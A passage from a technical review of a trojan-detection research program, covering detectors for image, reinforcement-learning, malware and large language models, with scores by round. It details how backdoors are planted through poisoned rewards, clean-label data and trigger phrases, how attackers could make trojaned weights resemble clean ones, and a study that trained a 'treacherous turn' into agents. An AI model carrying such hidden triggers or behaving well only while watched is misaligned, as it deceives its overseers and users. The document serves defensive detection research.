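SRI tried to keep more of the structure by designing permutation-invariant networks, which give the same output whatever the order of their inputs. This greatly reduces what a network has to learn. A general formula for three inputs, with terms up to the second order, has 13 coefficients. Permutation invariance leaves only four of them free: a constant and one multiplier each for the sum of the inputs, the sum of their squares, and the sum of the products of different inputs.

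Such a network can use patterns in a matrix that are lost when the weights are sorted. For example, a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) has the same sorted weights as one with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the squares of the row sums add up to 4 for the first matrix and 2 for the second, and swapping rows or columns does not change either total.

SRI could not fit the calculations for ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights into 24 gigabytes of memory, so it tried raw weights only on some small malware detectors. For other models, it summarized each layer in histograms of its weights and eigenvalues, which are closely related to singular values. These histograms did not depend on neuron order, and the network made the result independent of layer order too. The AUC was 0.88 in round 10 and 0.68 in round 11, far below the linear classifier's 0.99. Reese and colleagues suggest that the histograms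 contained too little information and that layer order may matter after all.

### Rounds 10 and 13 compared

The two object detection rounds give the clearest contrast between weight analysis and trigger inversion.

| | Round 10 | Round 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures | 2 | 3 |
| Sources of images | COCO | Synthetic street scenes and DOTA |
| Trojan effects | 2 | 4 |
| Training models per architecture, on average | 72 | 40 |
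| AUC of the linear classifier | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| AUC of ODSCAN | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The linear classifier needs separate coefficients for each architecture because the weights of two different designs do not correspond. Adding an architecture therefore leaves fewer training models for each. A second source of images divides them further, since fine-tuning on aerial photographs changes the weights differently from fine-tuning on street scenes. Cheng and colleagues' results indicate that each combination of architecture and image source in round 13 had between 15 and 32 training models, which also had to cover four trojan effects. Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50.

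A shortage of examples cannot fully explain the poor results in round 13, because round 15 also had three architectures and about 40 training models for each, yet the linear classifier scored 0.97 there. Huster and colleagues blame the different distributions and triggers of the training and test models in round 13. A classifier trained on how one group of trojans changes particular weights may fail to detect another group. None of the seven versions submitted scored above 0.56. The main version had a cross-entropy of 1.14, worse than always answering 0.5, so it often gave a high probability to the wrong answer.

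ODSCAN gets most of its evidence from the model under test. It needs a few clean images, a search procedure and some fixed thresholds, but no classifier trained on labeled models, so a change in the other models affects it much less. Because the testers changed the architectures, images, effects and triggers together, it is impossible to tell from the scores how much each contributed to the linear classifier's failure.

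Other methods fell between the two. ICSI's score of 0.75 shows that the weights in round 13 contained some evidence of trojans, and that broad statistics revealed more of it than individual weights did. SRI scored 0.51 by analyzing gradients, which show how the model's weights would change in response to inputs carrying a suspected trigger. It instead tested the model's behavior by measuring which classes the model confused on such inputs, and this scored 0.76, the same as the second-placed entry on the leaderboard.

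### Larger models hide trojans better

The object detectors in round 13 had roughly 35 to 44 million weights. Cheng and colleagues argue that a trojan is easy to hide in a model of this size. A small network has to change a few weights considerably to learn a trojan, while a large one can make small changes to many weights.

ICSI tested the effect of model size by keeping the dataset and trigger type fixed. Its detection accuracy fell as the models grew. The team warns that the models also differed in other ways. Larger models produce more features, so the classifier needs more examples to avoid overfitting, and trojans may be easier to detect in some architectures than in others, regardless of size.

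In round 9, the linear classifier likewise did better on question-answering models that used the less complex Electra and DistilBERT than on those that used RoBERTa. Huster and colleagues suggest that customers could make trojans easier to find by using models no larger than the task requires. They did not test this idea, and it would be hard to apply to general-purpose models because buyers want those to handle many tasks.

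Peter Bajcsy's group at NIST tried to measure spare capacity directly. It built a simulator that trains small networks in a web browser to sort colored dots into two classes. For each dot, every neuron in a layer is either on or off, so a layer of eight neurons has 256 possible patterns, or 128 per class. The group's measure of inefficiency compares the patterns a class uses with the number available. If a class uses four patterns equally often, the inefficiency is log<sub>2</sub>(128/4) = 5. If a trojan makes it use eight equally often, the inefficiency falls to log<sub>2</sub>(128/8) = 4. The researchers expected trojaned networks to use more of their capacity and so have lower values.

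In one experiment, a trojan lowered the inefficiency for one class by at least 0.45 and raised it for the other by at least 0.70. Making the trojan 2.25 times as large increased the changes by similar factors. But retraining the same network from new random weights produced a typical variation of about 0.46, so the smaller change is hard to distinguish from noise. With a more complicated arrangement of dots, the changes were only about 0.03. The method also requires a clean network trained for the same task as the suspect one, which a customer would not have. The experiments illustrate how a trojan can use spare capacity, but they are weak evidence that measuring inefficiency could detect one in a full-sized model.

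### Cost, evidence and example models

Reese and colleagues describe weight analysis as needing less computation because, once the classifier is trained, checking another model takes a single calculation. ICSI's detector took 2,974 seconds for all the models in round 15, or about 12 seconds each if that covers the 240 test models, while ODSCAN needed 431 seconds per model. In round 13, however, ICSI calculated singular values for a large number of tensors and took longer than ODSCAN, at 123,545 seconds in total, or about 668 seconds for each of the 185 test models.

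These times exclude training the example models. A simple image model takes five to ten hours to train, so training 50 from scratch would take 250 to 500 hours. Fine-tuning takes less time, but a customer would still have to guess what kinds of trojans to plant. In round 9, many of the linear classifiers did poorly because they had too few examples, with about 23 training models for each of nine combinations of task and architecture. When Huster and colleagues added models from the test set to the training data, all nine reached an AUC of at least 0.6 on the holdout set, with an average of 0.77.

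Trigger inversion also produces better evidence. It returns a trigger that the customer can paste onto a picture to see whether the model makes the error. Weight analysis returns a probability without showing which class is the target or what activates the trojan, so it gives little help to a customer who wants to reject a delivery or repair the model. An inverted trigger is not conclusive proof, though, because it may be a natural trojan.

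Both approaches are vulnerable to an attacker who knows about them. The attacker can make the trojan respond only to its exact trigger, and can also adjust the model's weights to resemble those of clean models.

The Indiana team proposed using weight analysis to screen models quickly and trigger inversion to confirm the suspicious ones. This would save time on a large collection, but any trojaned model that the screening missed would never be tested with trigger inversion. In round 13, screening with the linear classifier would have been little better than choosing models at random.

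## Reinforcement learning and malware rounds, late 2022 to 2024

In late 2022, the testers began to include models that examine files or network traffic for malicious software, and models that control an agent, such as a simulated robot. The best trojan detectors reached an AUC of 0.99 or higher in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 17, but only 0.72 in round 18.

| Round | Dataset | Task of the models | Training models | Test models |
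|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | cyber-pdf-dec2022 | Flag malicious PDF files | 120 | 120 |
| 14 | rl-lavaworld-jul2023 | Cross a grid with a line of lava | 238 | 238 |
| 16 | rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 | Cross a grid with scattered lava | 222 | 296 |
| 17 | cyber-apk-nov2023 | Flag malicious Android apps | 120 | 120 |
| 18 | cyber-network-c2-feb2024 | Flag traffic from hijacked computers | 48 | 48 |
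| – | cyber-network-c2-mar2024 | The same, with random addresses | 384 | 48 |
| – | cyber-pe-aug2024 | Identify how malware was packed | 120 | 462 |
| – | rl-colorful-memory-sep2024 | Find a matching object | 48 | 48 |
| – | rl-safetygymnasium-oct2024 | Drive a robot to a target | 80 | 80 |
| – | cyber-git-dec2024 | No description in the final report's account of these rounds | 60 | 60 |

A dash marks a dataset that the final report identifies only by name.

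### How a change in reward plants a trojan

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, a neural network called the policy turns an observation of the agent's surroundings into an action. Some actions earn a reward, a number that the designer uses to define success. Training runs many attempts, called episodes, and adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. An attacker changes the environment, because there is no fixed set of labeled examples to poison. In some episodes the trigger appears and the reward favors a different behavior. The agent earns the most by learning both behaviors and using the trigger to choose between them.

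In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted trojans of this kind in agents that played Atari video games, using a small gray square in the corner of the screen as the trigger. Several of these researchers later joined SRI's team in the program. The testers thought the gray square was too similar to their own image trojans, so they built environments in which the agent's input is not an image. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes the four environments. DRL stands for deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks as policies.

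### LavaWorld and its reward

In LavaWorld, the environment for round 14, the agent starts in the top-left corner of a grid and has to reach a green square in the bottom-right corner. A line of "lava" squares crosses the grid, with one gap. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right, and it sees only a block of seven by seven squares in front of it. Entering lava ends the episode. In a normal episode, an agent that reaches the goal at step *t* earns

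*R* = 1 − 0.9 × *t*/*T*

where *T* is the maximum number of steps. Everything else earns 0. If *T* is 100, reaching the goal at step 20 earns 0.82 and reaching it at step 60 earns 0.46, so training favors short routes.

For the trojan, the testers changed which square earns the reward:

| Event | Reward without the trigger | Reward with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches the goal | 1 − 0.9 × *t*/*T* | 0 |
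| Agent enters lava | 0 | Positive, and higher the sooner it happens |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

The agent observes a set of whole numbers, normally from 0 to 10, that encode what each square contains. The trigger either adds a number to every value or multiplies every value by it, and the testers chose the number and the operation for each trojaned agent. If the trigger adds 50, the network receives 58 instead of 8.

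The testers trained each trojaned agent in ten copies of the environment at once, eight normal and two poisoned. Ashcraft and colleagues examined 119 agents that had learned both behaviors. On average, these agents reached the goal in 98% to 99% of normal episodes and entered lava in 98% of episodes with the trigger. They earned slightly more reward with the trigger than without it, probably because lava is usually closer than the goal.

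### Triggers that can occur naturally

The altered numbers in LavaWorld never occur in normal use. To produce them, an attacker would have to intercept the signal between the agent's sensor and its network, and few attackers have that access to a system in use. For the other three environments, the testers therefore chose triggers that can occur in the normal environment, called in-distribution triggers. An attacker can activate one by arranging objects where the agent will see them.

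Such a trigger also has to be rare. If it often appears by chance, the agent will misbehave in ordinary tests and the buyer may notice.

**Randomized LavaWorld.** Round 16, which Majurski announced on 25 August 2023, replaced the line of lava with ten lava squares in random places. The trigger is a cross of five lava squares, which rarely forms by chance. From the time the agent sees the cross until the episode ends, it earns a reward only by entering one of those five squares.

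The trojan is harder to test than the one in LavaWorld because an agent may reach the goal without seeing the cross. A trojaned agent that hasn't seen the cross should still go to the goal, so the testers recorded whether the cross had come into view. The trojaned agents that Ashcraft and colleagues selected behaved as intended in 93% of episodes with a cross. Clean agents scored about 24% on the same test, presumably because they got credit for episodes in which they never saw the cross. The trojan's success rate when the agent saw the cross may therefore be a little below 93%.

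In Colorful Memory, the agent starts in a room that contains a ball or a key. It then goes down a corridor to a ball and a key, and must choose the one that matches the object in the room. It can't see the room from the end of the corridor, so the testers used recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. They thought these networks might also make trojans harder to detect.

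Each wall square has one of six random colors, and the trigger is a particular pattern of colors. An agent that has seen the pattern chooses the wrong object, so it has to remember both the object and the pattern. Nine squares at the end of the corridor can form about 10 million color patterns. The testers also used a pattern of three squares in the starting room, where 216 patterns are possible. A buyer who ran 1,000 ordinary episodes would see the three-square trigger about five times by chance.

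At first, many trojaned agents also chose the wrong object when the colors only resembled the trigger. The testers corrected this by changing a few squares of the trigger in some training episodes and rewarding the normal choice there. Half of the clean training environments for these agents contained these altered triggers.

Modified Safety Gymnasium is a physics simulation in which a wheeled robot must reach a green target and avoid a red hazard. The robot senses the direction and distance of objects with simulated lidar, which measures distance with light. Several cubes move at random. In poisoned episodes, two of the cubes keep fixed positions relative to the robot, for example one on each side, and the testers reverse the rewards so that the robot learns to drive into the hazard. Reese and colleagues compare the two cubes to bystanders secretly working for an attacker.

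Two cubes may end up on either side of the robot by chance, but they would almost never stay there while it moved. Ashcraft and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it debatable whether the trigger is in-distribution. The cubes staying beside the robot made no difference to their agents, because the agents' networks process only one moment at a time.

Some trojans were hard to plant. The table shows how many agents reached a 95% success rate in the testers' larger training experiments, which also included triggers and settings not described above.

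| Environment | Clean agents that learned the normal task | Trojaned agents that learned the trojan behavior |
|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 415 of 450 (92%) | 242 of 450 (54%) |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 496 of 496 (100%) | 99 of 741 (13%) |
| Colorful Memory | 90 of 180 (50%) | 242 of 360 (67%) |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 240 of 240 (100%) | 239 of 240 (99.6%) |

Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that in-distribution triggers can be harder for an agent to learn. The results for Randomized LavaWorld support this, but agents learned the trojan more often in Colorful Memory and Safety Gymnasium than in LavaWorld, the only environment with an unnatural trigger. The task and the training method probably matter at least as much as the type of trigger. A 13% success rate would not protect a buyer, since an attacker can discard the failed agents and deliver one that works.

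The argument that in-distribution triggers are more realistic is convincing for an attacker who can reach the agent's surroundings but not its electronics. It is less clear whether they are more dangerous overall, and Ashcraft and colleagues call for more experiments on this question. All four environments are toy problems, and nobody tested whether these trojans would work in a physical robot.

### How SRI's detector measures an agent's reaction to lava

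A trojaned agent avoids lava in normal episodes, so a buyer who watches it will see nothing wrong. *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the SRI team's detection method, which examines how strongly small changes in the observation affect the agent's choices.

Suppose lava is directly ahead and the policy gives the action "forward" a score of 2.00. The detector increases the number that represents the lava by 0.01. In a clean agent, the score might fall to 1.97, a change of −3 per unit, because lava ahead is a reason not to go forward. In a trojaned agent, the score might stay at 2.00. A Jacobian is a table of these rates of change, one for each combination of input and output.

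In an example from Reese and colleagues, a clean agent's reaction to the lava counts against moving into it, while a trojaned agent has no such negative reaction. They attribute the difference to training with the altered reward, which they say distorts the agent's estimate of how good or bad a situation is. A trojaned agent may place a high value on a position that should lead to failure, and some of this distortion remains when the trigger is absent.

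The detector works as follows:

1. It collects observations from normal episodes, without a trigger.
2. For each observation, it calculates how small changes in the input affect the score of every action. It does the same for the agent's value estimate, a prediction of how much reward will follow.
3. It adds a measure of how evenly the agent divides its probability among the possible actions.
4. It passes these numbers to a small neural network trained on labeled clean and trojaned agents. This network gives the same result whatever the order of the observations.

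Reese and colleagues discuss the method together with trigger inversion, but the method does not reconstruct a trigger or require information about what one looks like. It needs labeled agents to learn from and enough normal observations, preferably including some in which the agent is close to failure.

The method suits LavaWorld particularly well because lava is always bad for a clean agent. In Colorful Memory, the ball is the right choice in some episodes and the key in others, so a clean agent should not consistently avoid either object. A classifier might still find other differences in the Jacobians, but this simple explanation for why the method works would not apply.

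### Scores in rounds 14 and 16

Several weight analysis detectors also did well on these agents. Each cell in the table gives the AUC and then the cross-entropy that Reese and colleagues list.

| Team and method | Round 14 | Round 16 |
|---|---|---|
| SRI, reaction to input changes | 1.00 / 0.11 | 1.00 / 0.06 |
| SRI, weight histograms | 0.98 / 0.20 | – |
| ICSI, weight statistics | 0.99 / 0.09 | 0.95 / 0.23 |
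| Peraton, linear classifier | 1.00 / 0.08 | 0.89 / 0.69 |

Round 14 was easy for every method. This may be partly because the trigger feeds the network numbers many times larger than normal, and learning to respond to them could change the weights in an obvious way. The agents were also tiny, averaging about 0.3 megabytes per file.

In round 16, the average model file was about 69 megabytes and the trigger was a pattern of ordinary lava squares. SRI's method still ranked the agents almost perfectly, while both weight analysis methods lost accuracy. Their decline fits the finding from the object detection rounds that trojans are harder to detect in larger models, but the trigger and the environment had also changed. The linear classifier of Huster and colleagues had a cross-entropy of 0.69, no better than always predicting a probability of 0.5. It ranked most agents correctly, so its probabilities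 must have been poorly calibrated.

### The search for a treacherous turn

The testers also investigated whether an agent could develop a hidden behavior without anyone planting it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it a "treacherous turn" when an AI system behaves well while people can still stop it, then pursues a different goal once they can't. In one version of his example, a machine designed to make paperclips cooperates with its operators because they would otherwise shut it down, then starts converting everything, including people, into paperclips once it is free of their control.

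The testers built simple environments in which a signal or a second agent stood in for the human observer. They set the rewards to favor a treacherous turn, then trained agents in the usual way. Reese and colleagues report that no treacherous turn arose in any environment.

However, the testers easily trained one in by poisoning the training, as in the other rounds, and by imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy examples of the desired behavior. The result is in effect a trojan whose trigger is a change in supervision.

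No turn appeared without such help, but this is weak evidence that more capable systems would not develop one. The agents were small, the environments were simple, and Reese and colleagues do not report how many agents they trained. An agent that learns by trial and error also has to stumble on a successful strategy before training can reinforce it, and a turn that takes several steps may have been too hard for these agents to find.

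The testers also briefly tried planting trojans in groups of agents, since a harmful behavior spread among several agents could be harder to spot. They had some success in a pursuit game by retraining an existing agent with an altered reward, but other work in the program took priority.

### Triggers in malware detectors

Malware detectors are an obvious target for a trojan because the attacker often creates the file the model examines, and so can build the trigger that activates the trojan into the malware.

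The trigger in these rounds is a combination of properties or bytes that a real file could have. In most rounds, it is meant to make the model classify malicious content as harmless. The testers required the file or network message to remain valid, since malware that no longer works is useless to an attacker.

In rounds 12 and 18, and apparently in round 17, the testers put the trigger only into harmless training examples and left their labels correct. This is called a clean-label attack. It is harder to notice than the false labels in the traffic-sign experiments because a person who checked the labels would find no mistakes.

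The models in round 12 classified PDF files as harmless or malicious. They received only 135 numbers describing each file, such as its page count and the number of JavaScript objects in it. The trigger was a particular set of values for some of these numbers. The networks had only two to seven layers and were trained on data from 9,000 harmless and 10,982 malicious files.

The models in round 17 classified Android apps as malicious or harmless, using yes-or-no properties of apps that researchers had collected between 2010 and 2012. The testers limited the trigger to the hardware and permissions that an app lists in its manifest, a file that tells the phone what the app needs. The models were 99% accurate on a collection with 5,560 malicious and 123,453 harmless apps, but a model that called every app harmless would have been right about 96% of the time.

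**Network traffic.** The models in round 18 were designed to detect messages between hijacked computers and the criminals who control them. They processed the first 784 bytes of a network session as a grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, so the testers could use ResNets, a common type of image classifier. The trigger was a pattern in the content of the messages, which an attacker can change without damaging their routing information.

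Malware authors often use a packer, a tool that compresses or disguises a program. The August 2024 models identified the packer from the raw bytes of Windows malware. The trigger was an extra block of bytes in the file, which made a trojaned model more likely to output "upx", the name of a widely used packer. The trojan therefore caused the model to misidentify the packer but not to label the file harmless.

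The table shows the best results that Reese and colleagues list for each team in the three numbered rounds, again as AUC and cross-entropy.

| Round | ICSI | SRI |
|---|---|---|
| 12, PDF files | 0.99 / 0.15 | 0.91 / 0.39 |
| 17, Android apps | 0.99 / 0.11 | 0.99 / 0.29 |
| 18, network traffic | 0.72 / 0.97 | 0.71 / 0.65 |

SRI compared several methods on the small PDF models. A detector that summarized the weights in histograms scored 0.67, and one that learned from the raw weights scored 0.80. A third, the gradient analysis that did no better than guessing in round 13, scored 0.91. ICSI's simple weight statistics did better than all three.

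The testers had tried to make the Android round difficult. They ran existing detection methods on their models beforehand, and the best had an AUC of 0.87 overall and 0.62 on the hardest type of trigger. ICSI and SRI still reached 0.99, so those trial runs greatly underestimated what the performers' detectors could do with 120 labeled examples.

Both teams did far worse on network traffic. With 48 test models, an AUC of 0.72 has a margin of error of about ±0.15, but even the top of that range is well below 0.99. ICSI's cross-entropy of 0.97 was also worse than the score for always answering 0.5. The traffic models were about 61 megabytes each, compared with 8 for the Android models and less than 0.2 for the PDF models. Performers also had only 48 training models instead of 120. Either difference could have lowered the scores, but the results don't show whether one or both did.

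### Why the testers randomized the addresses

The traffic models had another problem. Every packet, the small unit in which data crosses a network, carries the addresses of the sending and receiving machines. If the malicious traffic in a recorded dataset comes from only a few machines, a model can score well by memorizing their addresses, without learning how malicious traffic differs from harmless traffic. Such a model would fail when an attacker used another machine.

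This shortcut could also cause errors in trojan detection. If a clean model has learned to classify any traffic with a certain address as harmless, inserting that address into malicious traffic may change the model's output, just as a planted trigger would.

The testers therefore released a second version in March 2024. They replaced the addresses in each packet with random ones and kept the task, the network designs and the poisoning method. They also increased the training set from 48 models to 384, so a higher score alone would not have shown that the addresses had caused the problem.

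Reese and colleagues' results tables for weight analysis and trigger inversion contain no scores for this second version, nor for packed programs, Colorful Memory, Safety Gymnasium or the December 2024 git dataset. They therefore do not show whether detectors could find a trojan in an agent that has to remember its trigger, or in one that responds to the movements of bystanders.

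## Large language model rounds, 2024

Meta's release of the LLaMA weights in February 2023 gave the test team large language models in which it could plant trojans. Two detection rounds followed in 2024. In round 19 (llm-pretrain-apr2024), four teams reached a perfect AUC of 1.00, but in llm-instruct-oct2024 the detectors scored below 0.6, close to guessing.

| | Round 19 | llm-instruct-oct2024 |
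|---|---|---|
| Training models | 12 | 11 |
| Test models | 12 | 136 |
| What the models learned to do | Continue a text | Follow instructions |
| Effect of the trigger | A fixed phrase appears | The answer changes in meaning, for example by adding an advertisement |
| Best AUC | 1.00 | Below 0.6 |

### What changes with a language model

A large language model writes an answer one token at a time, predicting each token from the text before it. It can produce any text, unlike the models in the earlier text rounds, which chose from a short list of labels or marked words in a passage.

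Trigger inversion had relied on a list of target classes, which the large language model rounds did not have. Llama 2, the Meta model that the testers fine-tuned for round 19, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10<sup>45</sup> possible ten-token responses. A method such as DBS needs a target answer because it measures how close each candidate trigger comes to producing that answer. If both the trigger and the target are unknown, the detector has to search for them together.

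The models' size was a problem for weight analysis. The round 19 models had about 7 billion weights each, more than 150 times as many as the object detectors in round 13. Performers also had only 12 labeled models, while Peraton's linear classifier had generally needed about 50.

The number of models was small partly because of the testers' own standards. Reese and colleagues report that the team trained 209 models and released 24 of them. A trojaned model had to answer more than 38% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing scores 25%. Each of its triggers also had to work more than 95% of the time.

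To plant these trojans, the testers inserted a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed target phrase into 1% or 2% of the fine-tuning texts. The target appeared either directly after the trigger or at a random point later in the text. NIST describes the models' task as next-token prediction, so the models learned to continue texts, not specifically to answer questions.

### How BAIT finds the target text

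The Purdue team's detector for language models, BAIT (Backdoor Scanning by Inverting Attack Target), searches for the target text rather than the trigger.

Suppose an attacker uses the trigger "silver kettle" and the target "Click the blue link". During fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the target one token at a time: "Click" after the trigger, "the" after "Click", "blue" after "Click the", and so on. When it predicts "blue", the text already contains "Click the", which strongly predicts "blue" by itself. The trigger is needed mainly to produce the first token. If someone supplies that token, the model tends to write the rest of the target without the trigger.

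BAIT uses this as follows:

1. It takes a set of ordinary prompts and adds the same token to each, as if the model had begun its answer with that token.
2. It reads the model's probabilities for the next token and averages them over the prompts.
3. It adds the token with the highest average and repeats the second step, so that a candidate text grows token by token.
4. It does this for every token in the vocabulary. If one of them leads to a text that stays highly probable whatever the prompt, BAIT reports a trojan and returns the text.

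The table shows an invented example with three prompts, which ask the model to name a fruit, explain how to boil an egg, and say who wrote *Hamlet*. The numbers are the probabilities of the next token.

| Answer so far | Next token | Fruit prompt | Egg prompt | *Hamlet* prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | the | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Click the | blue | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
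| Click the blue | link | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The | apple | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| The | best | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| The | play | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

After "The", the likely next token depends on the question, so no token has a high average probability across the questions. After "Click", the model continues the same way for all three questions, although none of them has anything to do with a link.

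The Purdue team proved that, under certain assumptions, the average probability of each later target token stays above a known minimum. The proof requires many prompts, but a real scan uses only a few, so the averages are imprecise and the correct token may not rank first. BAIT therefore keeps several of the most probable tokens at each step instead of one. It also measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens, and drops candidate texts when the spread is too wide.

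This lets BAIT try 32,000 starting tokens instead of 10<sup>45</sup> complete responses. It also needs no labeled example models, because it compares its final score, the Q-score, with a fixed threshold of 0.9.

Text that a clean model has memorized is a likely source of false alarms. Many models will continue "Once upon a" with "time" after almost any prompt. A short run of probable tokens is therefore weak evidence of a trojan, and even a long run could be a proverb or a standard copyright notice.

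### BAIT's test on 125 models

The Purdue team tested BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them trojaned:

| Source | Models |
|---|---|
| Round 19 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned by the team from four openly available designs | 110 |
| Fine-tuned by the team through OpenAI's paid service | 3 |

The team planted composite trojans in its own open models. These trojans produce the target output only if one trigger phrase appears in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model, and another appears in the user's message. Requiring both phrases makes the trigger harder to find by searching but has little effect on BAIT, which does not search for triggers.

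The team used the OpenAI models to test scanning without access to the weights. They fine-tuned each model on 200 examples, 20 of them poisoned, with targets such as a line of propaganda or a harmful computer command. BAIT can scan such models because it needs only the probabilities of their output tokens, which makes it useful to the many companies that rent language models and never see the weights.

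BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, while the five methods the team compared it with averaged 0.61. These included DBS and UAT, which had correctly classified most of the models in the earlier text rounds.

The gap is large, but the comparison was uneven because the five methods were built to find a trigger for a known answer. The team had to adapt them to search for a ten-token trigger and a 20-token target at the same time. When the team counted only exact matches with the target a method had found, the methods scored zero on almost every model, so it also accepted similar text. Their low average is better evidence of how hard it is to search for both texts at once than of how BAIT would compare with a detector designed for language models.

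The team had also made 113 of the 125 models itself, and all the trojans had a fixed target text, which BAIT requires. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes BAIT's published evaluation as covering 153 models of eight designs and six types of attack, with the same two averages. The Purdue team apparently added models before publication.

In round 19, BAIT had an AUC of 1.00, and it repeated this on a revised test set.

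### SRI's memorization score

SRI approached the problem through memorization. A language model that has seen a rare sentence many times during fine-tuning will often reproduce it, and a trojan's trigger and target are usually a rare sentence of this kind. The SRI team's memorization score measures how strongly the beginning of a sequence determines its end. For a beginning *x* and an end *y*, it is

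MS(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*, *y*) · log [P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) P(*y*))]

P(*x*, *y*) is the probability that the model produces the whole sequence, and P(*x*) and P(*y*) are the probabilities of the two parts on their own. The expression comes from mutual information, a standard measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

The fraction inside the logarithm is how many times more likely the end of a sequence is after its beginning than in general. Suppose a model writes "laboratory thermometer" with a probability of one in a million in general, but 0.9 after the word "mercury". The fraction is 900,000, and its natural logarithm is 13.7. If the beginning made the end only ten times as likely, the logarithm would be 2.3. The factor in front gives more weight to sequences that the model is likely to produce.

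P(*y*) is hard to calculate because it requires an average over everything that could come before *y*, so SRI estimated it from random samples. The detector generates candidate sequences from the model, tries dividing each one at different points, and keeps the division with the highest score. If a sequence scores above a threshold, the detector reports a trojan.

The method had an AUC of 1.00 in round 19. The team also used the method's score to find memorized training data in a public benchmark, where it improved slightly on existing methods. Clean models memorize text too, and the score does not show whether an attacker put the text there, which may limit its use for detecting trojans.

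In round 19, Purdue's cross-entropy was 0.32 and SRI's was 0.28, roughly what a detector would score if it always gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.75. Both teams' detectors ranked every trojaned model above every clean one, but their probabilities were far from certain.

### Why round 19 was easy

With six trojaned and six clean test models, a detector that guessed at random would rank them perfectly only once in 924 attempts, so luck does not explain four perfect scores. But 12 models are too few to distinguish an excellent detector from a fairly good one, because a detector that misses one trojan in ten would still catch all six about half the time.

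The trojaned models' output also exposed their triggers. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". When the testers gave the trojaned model the word "mercury" to continue, it always wrote "laboratory thermometer". In ordinary text, "mercury" can refer to the planet, the metal or the Roman god, and "laboratory thermometer" rarely follows it. The model had seen the full phrase so often during fine-tuning that the first word was enough to produce the rest. Reese and colleagues write that this made the trojans very easy to detect.

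The round 19 models learned to predict every token in their training texts, including the trigger. An attacker could probably avoid part of this problem by training a model to predict only the answers, not the users' questions, as chatbot developers often do. Such a model would be less likely to complete its own trigger, but it would still learn the target text token by token, so this precaution should not protect it from BAIT.

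Even among trojans with fixed phrases, the way the testers arranged the text made a difference. Analysts at the Software Engineering Institute examined 40 of the 209 models, including some that NIST had not released. They built a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's internal representation of a text:

1. They ran texts with and without the trigger through a model and recorded the representation of the last token after each layer.
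2. They averaged the representations of the texts that activated the trojan, and separately those of the texts that did not.
3. They scored new texts according to how far their representations lay in the direction from the second average to the first.

The analysts added only the trigger's last word to some of the texts without a trigger, so that the probe could not succeed just by recognizing that word.

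The probe's best AUC averaged 0.998 when the testers had placed the target directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when they had placed it at a random later point. The difference suggests that a target directly after its trigger leaves an unusually clear trace. In most models the signal reached nearly full strength by the fourth of 32 layers. A buyer could not use the probe to check a model, because it identifies inputs that activate a trojan and needs examples that contain the trigger.

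The same institute tested the four perfect detectors on models that NIST had rejected because none of their triggers reached the required 95% success rate. There were only 12 such models, and the detectors' results varied widely, with the worst falling to about chance. The target text of a trojan that works less often is probably also less predictable, which would weaken the signal that both BAIT and the memorization score depend on. By excluding these models, the 95% rule had therefore made the round easier.

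### Trojans that change the meaning of an answer

For the October round, the testers still used fixed words or phrases as triggers, but the trojaned response was no longer fixed. They used OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions and answers. An open Llama model wrote a second, trojaned version of each answer, and the testers fine-tuned their models on both versions, using the trojaned one when the trigger was present. The models had to learn what distinguished the two versions, because there was no single response to memorize.

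In one kind of trojan, the trigger makes the model answer the question correctly and then advertise a fictional product. For example, if a user asks how to remove a wine stain from a tablecloth, the model might explain how to use salt and cold water, then recommend an invented brand of stain remover. Without the trigger, it gives only the advice. Reese and colleagues report that the models wrote advertisements that were not in their training data and were often relevant to the question.

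BAIT searches for text that stays the same across prompts, but the wording of these advertisements varies. Advertisements for a stain remover and a suitcase may both sound enthusiastic without sharing a sequence of tokens. The advertisements also come after a normal answer, while BAIT tries its candidates at the start of the response.

The memorization score has a similar problem. The model may be almost certain to write an advertisement after the trigger, but the probability is spread over thousands of possible wordings, so each one gets a low score. If the trigger is a single word, the model also has no remaining phrase to complete.

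The detectors submitted for this round all had an AUC below 0.6 and a cross-entropy above 1.0. Always answering 0.5 would have given a better cross-entropy. With 136 test models, an AUC of 0.6 has a margin of error of about ±0.1, so even the best result may have been no better than guessing. The testers did not analyze which trojans were hardest to find, because detectors this poor would not have given reliable results. They had also skipped this analysis for round 19, because that round had 16 properties to compare but only 12 test models.

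The Purdue team writes that BAIT won "the two LLM rounds". If those include the October round, BAIT won that round with a score close to chance.

Given how BAIT works, the change in the response is a plausible main cause of the collapse, but it may not explain all of it. The models' training had also changed, from continuing texts to following instructions. The performers may also have put less work into the round because the program had by then shifted its emphasis to removing trojans. No team appears to have tested BAIT on October models with a fixed target, which would have separated these explanations.

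### Whether detection is obsolete

Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis". In their executive summary, they write that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". This is surprising because four teams in the program had just achieved perfect scores on large language models.

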